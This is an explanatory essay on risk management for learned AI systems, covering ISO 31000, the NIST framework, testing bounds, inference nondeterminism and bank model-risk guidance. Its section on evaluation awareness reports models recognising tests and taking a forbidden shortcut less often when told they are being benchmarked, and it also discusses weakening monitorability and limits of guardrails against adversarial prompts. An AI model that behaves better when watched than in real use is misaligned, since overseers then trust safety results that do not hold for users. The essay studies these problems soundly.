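# Risk management frameworks for probabilistic AI systems: how they are designed and why

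## What a risk management framework is

A risk management framework sets out in writing how an organisation decides which risks to take, who is responsible for them and how it will keep them within limits. Engineers, insurers and bankers used such frameworks long before anyone applied them to artificial intelligence. Regulators, standards bodies and AI developers have since written versions for systems that learn from data, because testers can measure only how often such a system is correct over many cases. These versions differ considerably in subject and legal force but share a small vocabulary and a basic procedure.

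Much of that common ground comes from two bodies. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, publishes *Risk management* (2018), a guide to managing any kind of risk, which practitioners usually call ISO 31000. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement and standards agency, adapted several of ISO's terms for AI in *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework.

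### Risk, risk tolerance and residual risk

Most AI frameworks use "risk" to mean the likelihood of a harmful event combined with its severity. ISO defines it more widely as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which includes good effects as well as bad ones. The two definitions can lead to different ratings of the same system, because an organisation that measures risk only against its own objectives may record a low risk for a product that seriously harms outsiders who never complain. NIST guards against this by counting harm to individuals, communities, society and the environment along with harm to the organisation. ISO partly addresses it by asking organisations to consider their obligations and the views of affected people when they set their risk criteria.

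The simplest way to combine likelihood and severity is to multiply them. Suppose a telephone company runs a chatbot that answers billing questions. The chatbot misquotes a fee about 5,000 times a year, and each mistake costs $20 to correct. The chatbot could also expose the whole customer database, which would cost the company $100 million. The security staff estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance of this each year.

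| Event | Likelihood per year | Severity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misquoted fee | 5,000 occurrences | $20 each | $100,000 |
| Leaked database | 1 in 1,000 | $100 million | $100,000 |

The two risks have the same score because multiplying likelihood by severity gives the average loss but doesn't show how much losses vary from year to year. Few managers would treat them alike. If the misquotes happen independently, their yearly cost stays within about 3 per cent of $100,000 in nineteen years out of twenty, so the company can budget for it. They would not be independent if a fee table were outdated, since the chatbot would repeat the same error to everyone who asked. The leak has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening in any year, but if it happens it may put the company out of business.

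It also leaves out how uncertain the numbers are. A year of complaints is enough to estimate the misquote rate fairly closely, but the company has no comparable evidence for a likelihood of 1 in 1,000. If the true figure were 1 in 100, the score would be $1 million, and the company would still have a 90 per cent chance of going ten years without a leak. The security staff therefore can't learn much from a clean record about which figure is right. ISO acknowledges that highly uncertain events are hard to quantify, that this matters most when the consequences are severe, and that a combination of techniques generally gives more insight. This is sensible, but the analyst still has to work out how to estimate the likelihood.

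Many organisations score likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 instead of estimating losses in money. Multiplying the scores creates the same problem, because a near-certain nuisance (5 × 1) and a remote disaster (1 × 5) both score 5. Showing the two scores separately at least lets a manager tell the two kinds of risk apart.

Risk tolerance is the amount of risk that an organisation is prepared to accept or that a law permits. NIST does not set a level. It expects organisations to follow the limits already imposed by their law, sector or profession, and to define a reasonable tolerance of their own where none exist. Two companies can therefore apply the framework to the same chatbot and both follow the guidance, even if one launches it and the other shelves it. NIST concedes that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable where people cannot settle how much risk is tolerable.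 It does say that development and deployment should cease safely when significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already occurring, or catastrophic risks are present. Work should not resume until the organisation can manage the risk sufficiently, though someone inside the organisation has to judge whether any of these conditions has been met in the first place.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after the chosen measures are in place. Suppose the telephone company limits the chatbot to the account of the customer it is talking to. A leak now exposes one account and costs perhaps $2,000. Ten such leaks a year would cost $20,000, and no single leak could bankrupt the company. The company has to compare this residual risk with its risk tolerance. NIST asks providers to document residual risk, partly because it falls directly on users and other affected people, who ought to know what they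 are exposed to. NIST also warns against trying to bring it to zero, because organisations cannot eliminate every failure, and those that expect to do so tend to spend scarce resources on the wrong risks.

### The ISO 31000 process

ISO uses "framework" to mean the standing arrangements by which top management issues a policy, provides staff and money, and names "risk owners", people with both the accountability and the authority to manage particular risks. It uses "process" to mean the steps those people then carry out. Writers on AI often use "framework" for both.

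The process begins with scope, context and criteria. The telephone company decides whether it is examining one chatbot or its whole customer service operation. It considers outside factors, such as privacy law and its contract with the software supplier, as well as its own staff and systems. Then it decides how to measure likelihood and consequences and how much risk to accept. ISO puts these criteria at the start of the assessment. A team that set its limit after seeing the results could always choose one just above them. ISO lets an organisation amend its criteria later, so setting them early only guards against this if someone records what changed and why.

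Risk assessment comes next, in three parts:

1. In identification, people find and describe the risks, including those whose sources they do not control. A fault in the supplier's language model belongs on the telephone company's list even though the company cannot repair it.
2. In analysis, they work out how likely each event is, what would follow from it, how well existing controls work and how confident they are in the estimates. They may use numbers, descriptions or a mixture. ISO wants them to report their assumptions and disagreements to the people who will decide.
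3. In evaluation, they compare the results with the criteria. They may conclude that the organisation should do nothing further, keep its present controls, consider new measures, study the risk more closely or reconsider the objective itself.

An organisation that decides to act moves on to treatment, ISO's word for doing something about a risk. ISO lists seven options, which practitioners commonly condense into four responses:

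- To avoid a risk is to give up the activity that creates it. The company does not launch the chatbot, or withdraws it.
- To reduce a risk is to remove its source, make the event less likely or make the consequences milder. Limiting the chatbot to one account at a time makes a leak milder.
- To transfer a risk is to pass some of the cost to somebody else, usually through insurance or a contract. ISO prefers the word "sharing", with reason. An insurer may pay the company after a leak, but the customers' addresses are still in the hands of strangers.
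- To accept a risk is to keep it by informed decision. ISO's option of taking on more risk to pursue an opportunity fits here too.

An organisation can combine these responses. The telephone company might reduce the leak risk, insure against part of what is left and accept the rest. ISO says a treatment plan should record the reasons for the choice, who approves it and who carries it out, the resources, the deadlines and the measures of success. After carrying out the plan, the organisation checks whether the treatment worked and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If the risk is still too high, the organisation treats it again. If no treatment does enough, ISO says the organisation should record the risk and keep it under review.

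ISO also warns that a treatment may fail or introduce new risks. For instance, the company could have an employee approve each of the chatbot's answers about fees. After several weeks of correct answers, the employee may start approving them without reading them, and managers who believe that a person is checking may drop other safeguards.

Throughout the process, the organisation monitors and reviews its risks and measures, keeps records, reports to those in charge, and communicates and consults. In ISO's terms, communication gives people information, while consultation collects their views so that these can influence a decision. Telling customers that a chatbot will handle their bills is only communication. ISO describes the process as iterative, although diagrams usually show it as a sequence. For example, a complaint after launch can send the company back to its first list of risks.

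### Guidance, standards, laws and company policies

Frameworks with similar steps can have very different consequences for an organisation that ignores them. It helps to ask who wrote each framework, who checks whether organisations follow it, and what happens to those that don't.

| Kind of framework | Who checks | Consequence of not following it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary guidance | The organisation itself | None in law | ISO 31000, the NIST framework |
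| Certifiable standard | An outside auditor | No certificate, or loss of one | ISO/IEC 42001, for AI management systems |
| Binding law | A public authority or a court | Penalties or an order to withdraw a product | The EU AI Act |
| Company policy | The company, sometimes with outside reviewers | Whatever the company or public pressure imposes | An AI developer's own safety framework |

ISO 31000 is an international standard, but it only gives guidance. ISO says organisations cannot use it for certification, although they can compare their practices with it. A certifiable standard contains requirements that an auditor can check one by one. The main certifiable standard for AI covers a management system, meaning the policies, roles and recurring reviews by which an organisation controls an activity. The certificate covers how the organisation runs itself, so a certified organisation can still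 produce a bad model.

NIST's framework is also voluntary. Congress directed the agency to produce it, and NIST drew on public and private contributions, according to NIST's *Advancing Artificial Intelligence*. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 that told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence", which is why recent NIST papers use that term. In the passage that NIST quotes, the order gives SI the same meaning that federal law already gave to AI.

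A law binds everyone within its scope, whether or not they find it useful, while a company policy binds only the company, which can usually rewrite it. The policy may still be stricter or more specific than any law, particularly where legislators have not yet acted.

Contracts and laws can also give a document force. A hospital's purchase contract can require a supplier to follow the NIST framework, for example, but that contract doesn't bind the supplier's competitors. Under European Union law, those who follow a type of technical standard called a harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the matching legal duty.

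### Providers, deployers and the life cycle

A provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and a deployer uses it. In the telephone example, the software firm that sells the chatbot is the provider and the telephone company is the deployer. A bank that builds a model for its own lending is both. A long supply chain may include several companies that each build on another's work.

The split matters because neither party sees the whole risk. The provider knows how it trained the system and what its tests found, but often does not know what customers will do with the product. The deployer knows its customers and its purpose, but may have no access to the training data. NIST observes that deployers may not recognise that their use brings risks the developer never considered. For example, a chatbot that performs well on general questions might be a poor choice for customers who are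 about to lose their telephone service over a disputed bill. The two organisations may also measure risk differently, and the provider may not disclose its method. NIST holds that all the parties share responsibility for a trustworthy system. That principle is fair, but contracts and laws have to settle which party a customer should contact when the chatbot gets a bill wrong.

Risks also change over the life cycle, the span from the first idea for a system to its retirement. Organisations divide it up differently, but a typical sequence runs as follows:

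1. Design: people decide what the system is for, who will use it and whether AI suits the task at all.
2. Data collection and training: developers gather examples and fit a model to them.
3. Validation: people, preferably other than those who built the model, check that it is sound and fit for its use.
4. Deployment: the deployer connects the system to its own records, staff and customers.
5. Operation: the deployer watches the results, deals with incidents and installs updates, some of which call for fresh validation.
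6. Retirement: the deployer withdraws the system.

Avoiding a risk is cheapest during design, before a company has spent much on the use that creates it. However, most evidence about the risk arrives later. NIST notes that measurements early in the life cycle may differ from later ones, that some risks are not apparent at first and grow as a system adapts, and that laboratory results may not match those in ordinary use. Approval at launch is therefore based on partial evidence, and whoever gives it should also state which findings would require reconsidering the decision.

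The telephone company also needs a plan for retiring the chatbot. It must decide how long to keep the stored conversations, which it may need if a customer disputes an old answer, and find people to handle billing questions again. If it dismissed its billing staff when it introduced the chatbot, switching the chatbot off in an emergency will be harder than the company assumed in its original risk plan.

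## Why learned systems are not managed like deterministic software

Before chatbots, companies managed the risks of critical software mainly by checking the program against rules people had written. A system that learns from data has no written rules for most of what it does, so the people responsible for it rely more on test samples, limits on use and monitoring after launch. Writers often explain the difference by calling such systems "probabilistic", which can mean that a system learned its behaviour from a sample, that it may give different outputs for the same input, or that its outputs are probabilities.

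### Three meanings of "probabilistic"

In outline, a developer collects examples, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit those examples well. Nobody writes down how the model should treat cases outside the sample, so people have no rule for deriving the answer in any one case, though they can estimate how often the model handles such cases correctly.

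A chatbot can give different answers to the same question. The language model behind it writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much the choice varies. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token.

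Some models output a probability, such as a 4 per cent chance that a borrower will default. Testers check whether such a model is calibrated, meaning that about 4 in every 100 borrowers given that probability actually default. A single default among them doesn't show that the model was wrong.

These properties can occur separately. A hand-written lottery program gives varying outputs but involves no learning. A trained network that reads account numbers from scanned forms may have frozen weights and make no random choices, so it always gives the same answer for the same image. Its owners still cannot predict whether it will read the next untidy form correctly. They can only estimate the chance from its accuracy on similar forms. Running the same form through it again adds no information, because any mistake will recur.

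Language models usually give varying answers to the same request even at temperature zero, a setting that ought to make them repeatable. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, reports sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero and receiving 80 different answers. The most common answer appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave the physicist's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City.

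A language model's answer to a prompt can depend on how busy the service is, because computers round numbers as they add them and the order of addition can change the result. For example, a computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server processes requests from many users together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer depends on that token.

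Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a separate trial with a smaller model, the fix increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34 per cent with a later version of the fix. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 conference paper, found that changing the number or version of the chips can also change the answers.

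Repeatability is worth having if a company has to reconstruct a disputed answer, but it does not make the answer correct. A repeatable model that misquotes a fee will misquote it to every customer who asks in the same words. Learning from a sample is therefore the most important of the three properties for risk management.

### How engineers check conventional software

Engineers who write software for aircraft or medical pumps start from written requirements. The same approach applies to less dangerous software, such as a billing program. Suppose a telephone company requires a $5 fee on any bill paid more than 14 days late. A programmer turns this rule into a few lines of code, and a tester checks a payment made 14 days late, which should incur no fee, and one made 15 days late, which should.

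The engineers then record which code and tests belong to each requirement, a practice called traceability. The records help them find requirements that no code implements, as well as code that meets no requirement and may do something nobody asked for. The engineers also measure code coverage, the share of the program that the tests run. Under the industry's guidance, tests for the most critical aircraft software should show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

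Traceability also helps when something changes. If the company extends the grace period to 21 days, the team can use its records to find which lines and tests to revisit. A reviewer can read the changed line, and the team can rerun the other tests to check whether any other behavior has changed.

Now suppose the company wants its chatbot to explain late fees. It can still require the chatbot to "explain the fee correctly", but nobody can divide that requirement into smaller rules and point to the part of the model that carries out each one. The program that runs the model consists largely of multiplication and addition, and almost any question runs nearly all of its lines. One question can therefore bring coverage close to 100 per cent, yet the tester learns nothing from that figure about how the chatbot will answer the next question.

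Changes are just as hard to review. Retraining the model to correct its answers about late fees may alter billions of weights, and a reviewer comparing the two versions sees only different numbers. The company also has to test the chatbot on unrelated subjects, because no record shows which answers stayed the same.

Conventional methods still work for the ordinary code around the model. The check that limits the chatbot to one customer's account is a written rule that engineers can trace and test. A hand-written program can also calculate the fee, so that the model only phrases the reply. Where a mistake would be severe, it makes sense to give such code as much of the work as possible.

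### NIST's list of differences

An appendix to NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) lists 14 risks that are new or greater in AI than in traditional software. The list gives little explanation, but nearly all the risks concern data, opacity, emergent behaviour, drift or testing.

A model depends on its data because examples take the place of a specification. NIST warns that the examples may not represent the setting where the model will be used, and that the "ground truth", the correct answers used to judge the model, may not exist or may be unavailable. If the telephone company trains its chatbot on old conversations with staff, the model will pick up the staff's mistakes and learn nothing from customers who hung up while waiting. The records may show when a conversation ended but not whether the answer was right. The volume of data makes these gaps hard to find by reading. Combining data also creates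 a privacy risk, because records can together reveal something that none of them revealed alone.

A model is opaque because of how it stores what it has learned. NIST describes systems with billions or even trillions of decision points inside more traditional software. Engineers can read every weight, but each weight contributes to many outputs and each output depends on many weights, so when the chatbot misquotes a fee, they usually have no single place to look for the cause. An outsider also cannot easily repeat the training to see whether the same fault appears.

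Large models show emergent behaviour, which nobody designed. A language model trained to predict text may also be able to translate or write code. Nobody specified these abilities, so nobody documented how they might fail. Many companies build on a model that another developer has pre-trained on a broad collection of data. NIST notes that this can improve performance but also increase statistical uncertainty and make bias harder to manage. The company inherits properties it did not choose, and further training, or even an accidental change in it, may fundamentally alter the model's performance.

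Drift makes earlier test results unreliable, and it happens in two ways. If a company launches a new price plan, customers begin asking questions that were rare in the training data. If a regulator changes the rules on late fees, the questions stay the same but the correct answers change. Both can happen without any change to the model. For example, a model that predicts sepsis can lose accuracy when a hospital's mix of patients changes. Banks use an index to compare current applicants with those in the original data. NIST therefore expects AI systems to need more frequent maintenance, with triggers for when to carry it out.

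These problems also make testing harder, partly because testers have trouble deciding what to test without detailed requirements. NIST considers testing standards for AI underdeveloped, and doubts that developers can document any but the simplest systems to the standard of traditional engineering. It also says that developers cannot predict or detect side effects beyond statistical measures, so a team may know how often a model fails without knowing which case will fail next. The only item on NIST's list outside these groups is the environmental impact of the computing.

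### How much a clean test run can show

Suppose the telephone company tests its chatbot on 1,000 questions, chosen at random from those that customers ask, and finds no failures. This is evidence that the chatbot rarely fails on such questions, but it doesn't prove that the chatbot never fails.

If the true failure rate is *p*, one test passes with probability 1 − *p*, and 1,000 independent tests all pass with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. That probability is 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.003 and smaller when *p* is higher, so statisticians call 0.003 the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. For *n* tests without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three.

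| Tests without a failure | 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate | Possible failures a day at 100,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 per cent | about 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 per cent | about 300 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 per cent | about 30 |
| 300,000 | 0.001 per cent | about 1 |

The clean run could also have come from a chatbot that fails three times a day or never, so the bound is not an estimate of the failure rate. A company that can tolerate only one failure a day at this volume needs about 300,000 clean tests to bring the bound down to that level, and someone has to judge each answer correctly. A single failure among the first 1,000 tests would raise the bound to about 474 failures a day.

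The overall result can also obscure a higher failure rate in one group. If only 20 of the 1,000 questions were in Spanish and the chatbot passed all 20, the upper bound on its failure rate for Spanish speakers is about 14 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, that they come from the same population as the real cases, and that the system stays the same. A thousand rewordings of ten questions provide much less information than 1,000 separate questions. After drift, an older sample no longer represents current customers. Strictly speaking, the count of clean tests should restart at zero when a provider updates the model.

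Adversaries break the assumption about the population more thoroughly, because they choose their inputs. A failure that affects one question in ten million hardly matters if customers ask at random, but an adversary can search for that question and, once they find it, send it every minute. The average failure rate then has little bearing on how often the system fails.

### Getting the right answer every time

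Repeated tests of current models show that a single score can be misleading. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 short tasks that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The tasks form 136 families of four closely related prompts. Each model answered every prompt six times, without tools. The researchers used these runs to calculate how often a model would be right on one try, on at least one of four tries, on all four tries, and on all four tries at all four prompts in a family (16 correct answers out of 16).

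| Model | One try | At least one of four | All four | All 16 in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on one try but averaged 85.8 per cent on whole families. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 grew from 6.6 points on one try to 29.4 points on whole families, although some of that came from Claude's refusals to answer.

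The columns also distinguish prompts that a model fails consistently from prompts that it fails only sometimes. GPT-6.2 Astra scores almost the same whether it must be right at least once in four tries or every time, so it fails a few prompts nearly every time and gets the others right nearly every time. If failures occurred at random, a model with the same single-try score would complete a family only about 70 per cent of the time. Testers can find consistent failures like these by trying each prompt once. With Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one correct answer is much weaker evidence that the next attempt at the same prompt will succeed. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on families came from prompts that a model failed on all six runs, and half from prompts that it sometimes got right.

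A model's result on one prompt did not reliably predict its result on a similar one. Among the 12 best models, between 61 and 85 per cent of the prompt families with any failure had failures on just one of their four prompts. This undermines the standard software testing practice of checking one case and skipping similar ones. A tester of the late-fee program can check a payment on day 20 and skip day 21 because the same lines of code handle both, but cannot apply that reasoning to two similar questions put to a learned model.

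Different models also tended to fail on the same prompts. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. If a company uses a second model to check the first, both may therefore miss the same cases.

Kelly and colleagues built their tasks from prompts that had already caused some model to fail, so the scores do not estimate error rates in everyday use. But they show why a company that needs a task done correctly every time should test for that directly.

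### Models that recognise a test

The testing bound also holds only if a model behaves in tests as it does in ordinary use. That was a safe assumption for a billing program, but it is less safe for models that can recognise a test, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests new models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor these systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected. In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 per cent of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the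 findings. Chow (2026) reported in June, in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to near the American level within a few months.

A model can recognise a test without acting differently, and the evidence on whether recognition changes behaviour is mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for substantially raised or lowered its success rate, depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

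A small experiment on a different model suggests the opposite. In the LessWrong forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced how often Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut from 34 to 7 per cent of runs. It barely affected the previous version, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. The author calls the result very tentative, and it comes from a single, rather artificial task.

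If a model did behave this way more generally, extra tests would not help. A million recognisable tests would give a very precise figure of 7 per cent, while users met a rate of 34 per cent. The developer's own reports may not settle the matter. Anthropic found that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, but cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives almost no indication of the effect's size or direction. The most direct remedy is to compare test results with records of real use, which Hsu and Arnesen say OpenAI has begun to do.

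### Vassilev's proof about guardrails

Developers use guardrails, such as rules, filters and monitors, to block forbidden requests to their models. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2026), a scientist at NIST, argues that no fixed, finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt, which would mean that developers can never finish defending a model against adversaries. The argument adapts the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that a finite set of mathematical rules cannot prove every true mathematical statement.

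The proof treats guardrails as a checker, a procedure that accepts a statement about a prompt only if the statement is true and comes with a proof that the checker can verify. The policy forbids infinitely many prompts, since anyone can make a longer version of a forbidden one. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Choose a large number *n* and consider the statement "every program that outputs prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits". Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
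2. Suppose the checker could verify this statement for one of them. Someone could then write a program that works through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, from the shortest upwards, until the checker accepts a proof. The program would then output the prompt in question.
3. That program would be short. It needs a fixed amount of code plus the number *n*, which takes only about 30 bits to write if *n* is a billion.
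4. A program much shorter than *n* bits would then output a prompt that supposedly needs a longer one. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the statement, even though it is true of infinitely many prompts.

Vassilev concludes from this that some adversarial prompts will evade any given policy. That conclusion goes further than the four steps justify. The statement that defeats the checker concerns the length of a program, and a filter can block a prompt without any information about that length. A filter that blocked every prompt would also let no forbidden one through, so the conclusion is more persuasive for a system that has to remain useful. As Vassilev also argues, people can express the same intention in practically unlimited ways, and a finite list of rules cannot anticipate all of them. Vassilev extends the theorem to real models, which accept only a limited amount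 of text at once, but even with that limit there are far too many possible prompts to test.

Organisations therefore have to keep managing a system's risks after approving it for launch. In its account of the proof from June 2026, NIST recommends that they keep searching for new weaknesses, update their guardrails when they find one, and prepare to limit the damage and recover when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make an attack cost more than attackers can afford.

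The theorem holds whether attacks on guardrails succeed once in ten attempts or once in ten billion, and it provides no method for finding the prompts that work. Updates can therefore still be worth making. The theorem also covers only what a prompt could draw out of the system. If the telephone company's chatbot has no access to other customers' accounts, no prompt will make it reveal them.

### Ordinary software fails too

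Conventional programs also fail without warning, and large ones have more possible inputs than anyone can test. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued that testing cannot feasibly establish how reliable such software is. Aircraft designers may want a critical system to fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would shorten the test to about 340 years.

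Butler and Finelli also considered whether engineers could avoid the problem by having separate teams write versions of a program and combining the outputs by vote. The combined failure rate would be tiny if the versions failed independently, but nobody can assume that they do. Kelly and colleagues found that different models fail on the same prompts, which raises a similar doubt about using one model to check another.

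The objection is right about testing. The rule of three applies to any system judged only by its outputs, whether a programmer wrote it or training produced it. The difficulty of proving very low failure rates is not unique to AI, although NIST calls the risks of AI "in many ways unique".

Engineers cannot test a flight control program for 340,000 years, but they can read it, trace each part to a requirement and sometimes prove that it has a particular property. When it fails, they can usually find the faulty line, correct it and work out what else depends on it. Most of this evidence beyond testing is missing for a large learned model. Its developers can retrain it or add a filter after a failure, but they have to test it again to find out whether the change worked and what else it affected.

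This also changes what an organisation has to decide beforehand. A wrong late fee from the billing program is a defect, and the company can reasonably promise to correct it. A chatbot will give some wrong answers even when everyone has done their work properly, so the company has to decide how many it can tolerate, who will count them and how many it would take to switch the chatbot off.

Learned systems and deterministic software differ partly in degree. A credit-scoring formula with eight inputs may have coefficients learned from data, but a reviewer can read all eight and question one that lowers a person's score for having a higher income. A forty-year-old billing program whose programmers have retired may be harder to understand. People choosing how to oversee a system learn more from asking whether anyone can state its correct output in advance and find the part that produces it than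 from asking whether the supplier calls it AI.

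## Model risk guidance for banks, 2011 to 2026

Banks used statistical models to score loan applicants long before chatbots, so they already had to manage learned systems. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance in 1997 on examining credit-scoring models and in 2000 on validating models. In April 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, issued broader guidance that bankers call SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, adopted it in 2017.

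The 2026 American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* traces SR 11-7 to the 2008 financial crisis, when banks lost heavily after relying on models that underestimated how closely losses would move together under stress. In the OCC's 2011 announcement, OCC official Mark Levonian said banks should treat model risk like other risks.

### What counts as a model, and what can go wrong

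The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defines a model as a quantitative method that "applies statistical, economic, financial, or mathematical theories, techniques, and assumptions" to turn input data into quantitative estimates. A one-page formula, a neural network, and a method that relies on expert opinion all qualify if they produce such an estimate.

Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on wrong or misused model outputs. It has two main sources. The first is an error in the model. For example, a programmer building a bank's model to predict car-loan defaults might record every missing income as zero, so the model would treat people who left the box blank as if they had no income. The second is misuse of a sound model, such as applying the car-loan model to mortgages.

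A bank can also misuse a model without deciding to. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the full guidance attached to the letter, gives the example of a model that ends up outside the environment it was designed for because markets or customers have changed. On this view, drift is a form of misuse. Testers therefore cannot find all model risk by examining the model, because some of it depends on how the bank is currently using it.

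### Effective challenge

SR 11-7's guiding principle is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. The Federal Reserve and OCC say this depends on three things:

- Incentives: challengers have more reason to be critical if they work separately from the developers and if the bank's pay and culture support them.
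- Competence: they need enough technical skill to analyse the model.
- Influence: they need the authority, standing and backing from senior managers to make sure that somebody acts on what they find.

An analyst who finds a serious error in a model but cannot delay its launch has competence without influence. The regulators warn that people who use a model every day are less likely to question a result that benefits them. A lending team with a sales target will soon complain if the model rejects good customers. It has much less reason to complain if the model approves too many bad ones, and the resulting losses may take a year or more to appear. Banks should therefore also seek criticism from outside the business line.

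Challengers also need to know which models exist. Under SR 11-7, banks should keep an inventory of models in use, in development or recently retired. The inventory helps challengers find risks that reviewing a single model would not reveal. If the mortgage, car-loan and capital-planning models all use the same unemployment forecast, an error in it will make all three wrong at once.

### Validation in three parts

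Staff who neither built nor use the model, and who have no stake in the verdict, should generally carry out its validation. Developers may do some of the work if an independent party reviews it critically. The Federal Reserve applies the same expectations to purchased models and asks for a review of every model at least once a year. It divides validation into three parts:

1. In evaluating conceptual soundness, reviewers examine the design of the model and the evidence for its methods and variables. If the car-loan model marks people down for having moved house recently, they ask whether research or industry practice supports this.
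2. In ongoing monitoring, they check that the bank is using the model as intended and that it still works. They consider whether changes in products, customers or markets call for an adjustment, and may compare its estimates with those of another model.
3. In outcomes analysis, they compare predictions with what happened. One form of this, back-testing, uses a period that the developers did not use to build the model.

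If a model gives each of 10,000 borrowers a 4 per cent chance of default, the bank expects 400 defaults. If borrowers defaulted independently, the number would fall between about 360 and 440 in 95 per cent of cases, so chance would be a poor explanation for 600 defaults. But borrowers do not default independently in a recession, and reviewers still have to work out whether the model was wrong or the economy changed. Model errors are easier to miss in good times, and the Federal Reserve notes that validation matters then too, because estimates of loss can become overly optimistic.

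Outcomes are the most direct evidence of whether a model works, but a bank must wait a year to learn whether a one-year prediction was right, and it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Reviewers can assess a model's conceptual soundness before launch, and monitoring provides some evidence before the outcomes are known. If a bank cannot use one of these methods, the Federal Reserve expects it to tell senior management and compensate, for instance by restricting the model's use or adjusting its output.

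### A monitoring example: the population stability index

Many lenders monitor drift with the population stability index, which compares the scores of current applicants with those of the population on which the developers built the model. The bank divides the scores into bands and calculates, for each band,

(actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share ÷ expected share)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The index is the sum over all the bands. In this example the share of low scores has risen from 20 to 35 per cent:

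| Score band | Expected share | Actual share | Difference | ln(actual ÷ expected) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 35% | +0.15 | +0.560 | 0.084 |
| Middle | 50% | 45% | −0.05 | −0.105 | 0.005 |
| High | 30% | 20% | −0.10 | −0.405 | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | | 0.130 |

The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so no contribution is negative and shifts in different bands cannot cancel each other out. By custom, lenders treat an index below 0.1 as little change, one between 0.1 and 0.25 (such as 0.13) as a moderate shift to investigate, and one above 0.25 as a major shift that may require rebuilding the model.

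These limits are conventions, and some lenders put the upper one at 0.2. SR 11-7 prescribes neither the index nor the limits, although it calls for banks to set thresholds of acceptability beforehand. The result also depends on how the bank draws the bands. Merging the low and middle bands in the example reduces the index to about 0.05, which suggests little change. Small samples can produce false alarms. With ten equal bands and only 100 new applicants, the index would exceed 0.1 about a third of the time even if the population had not changed.

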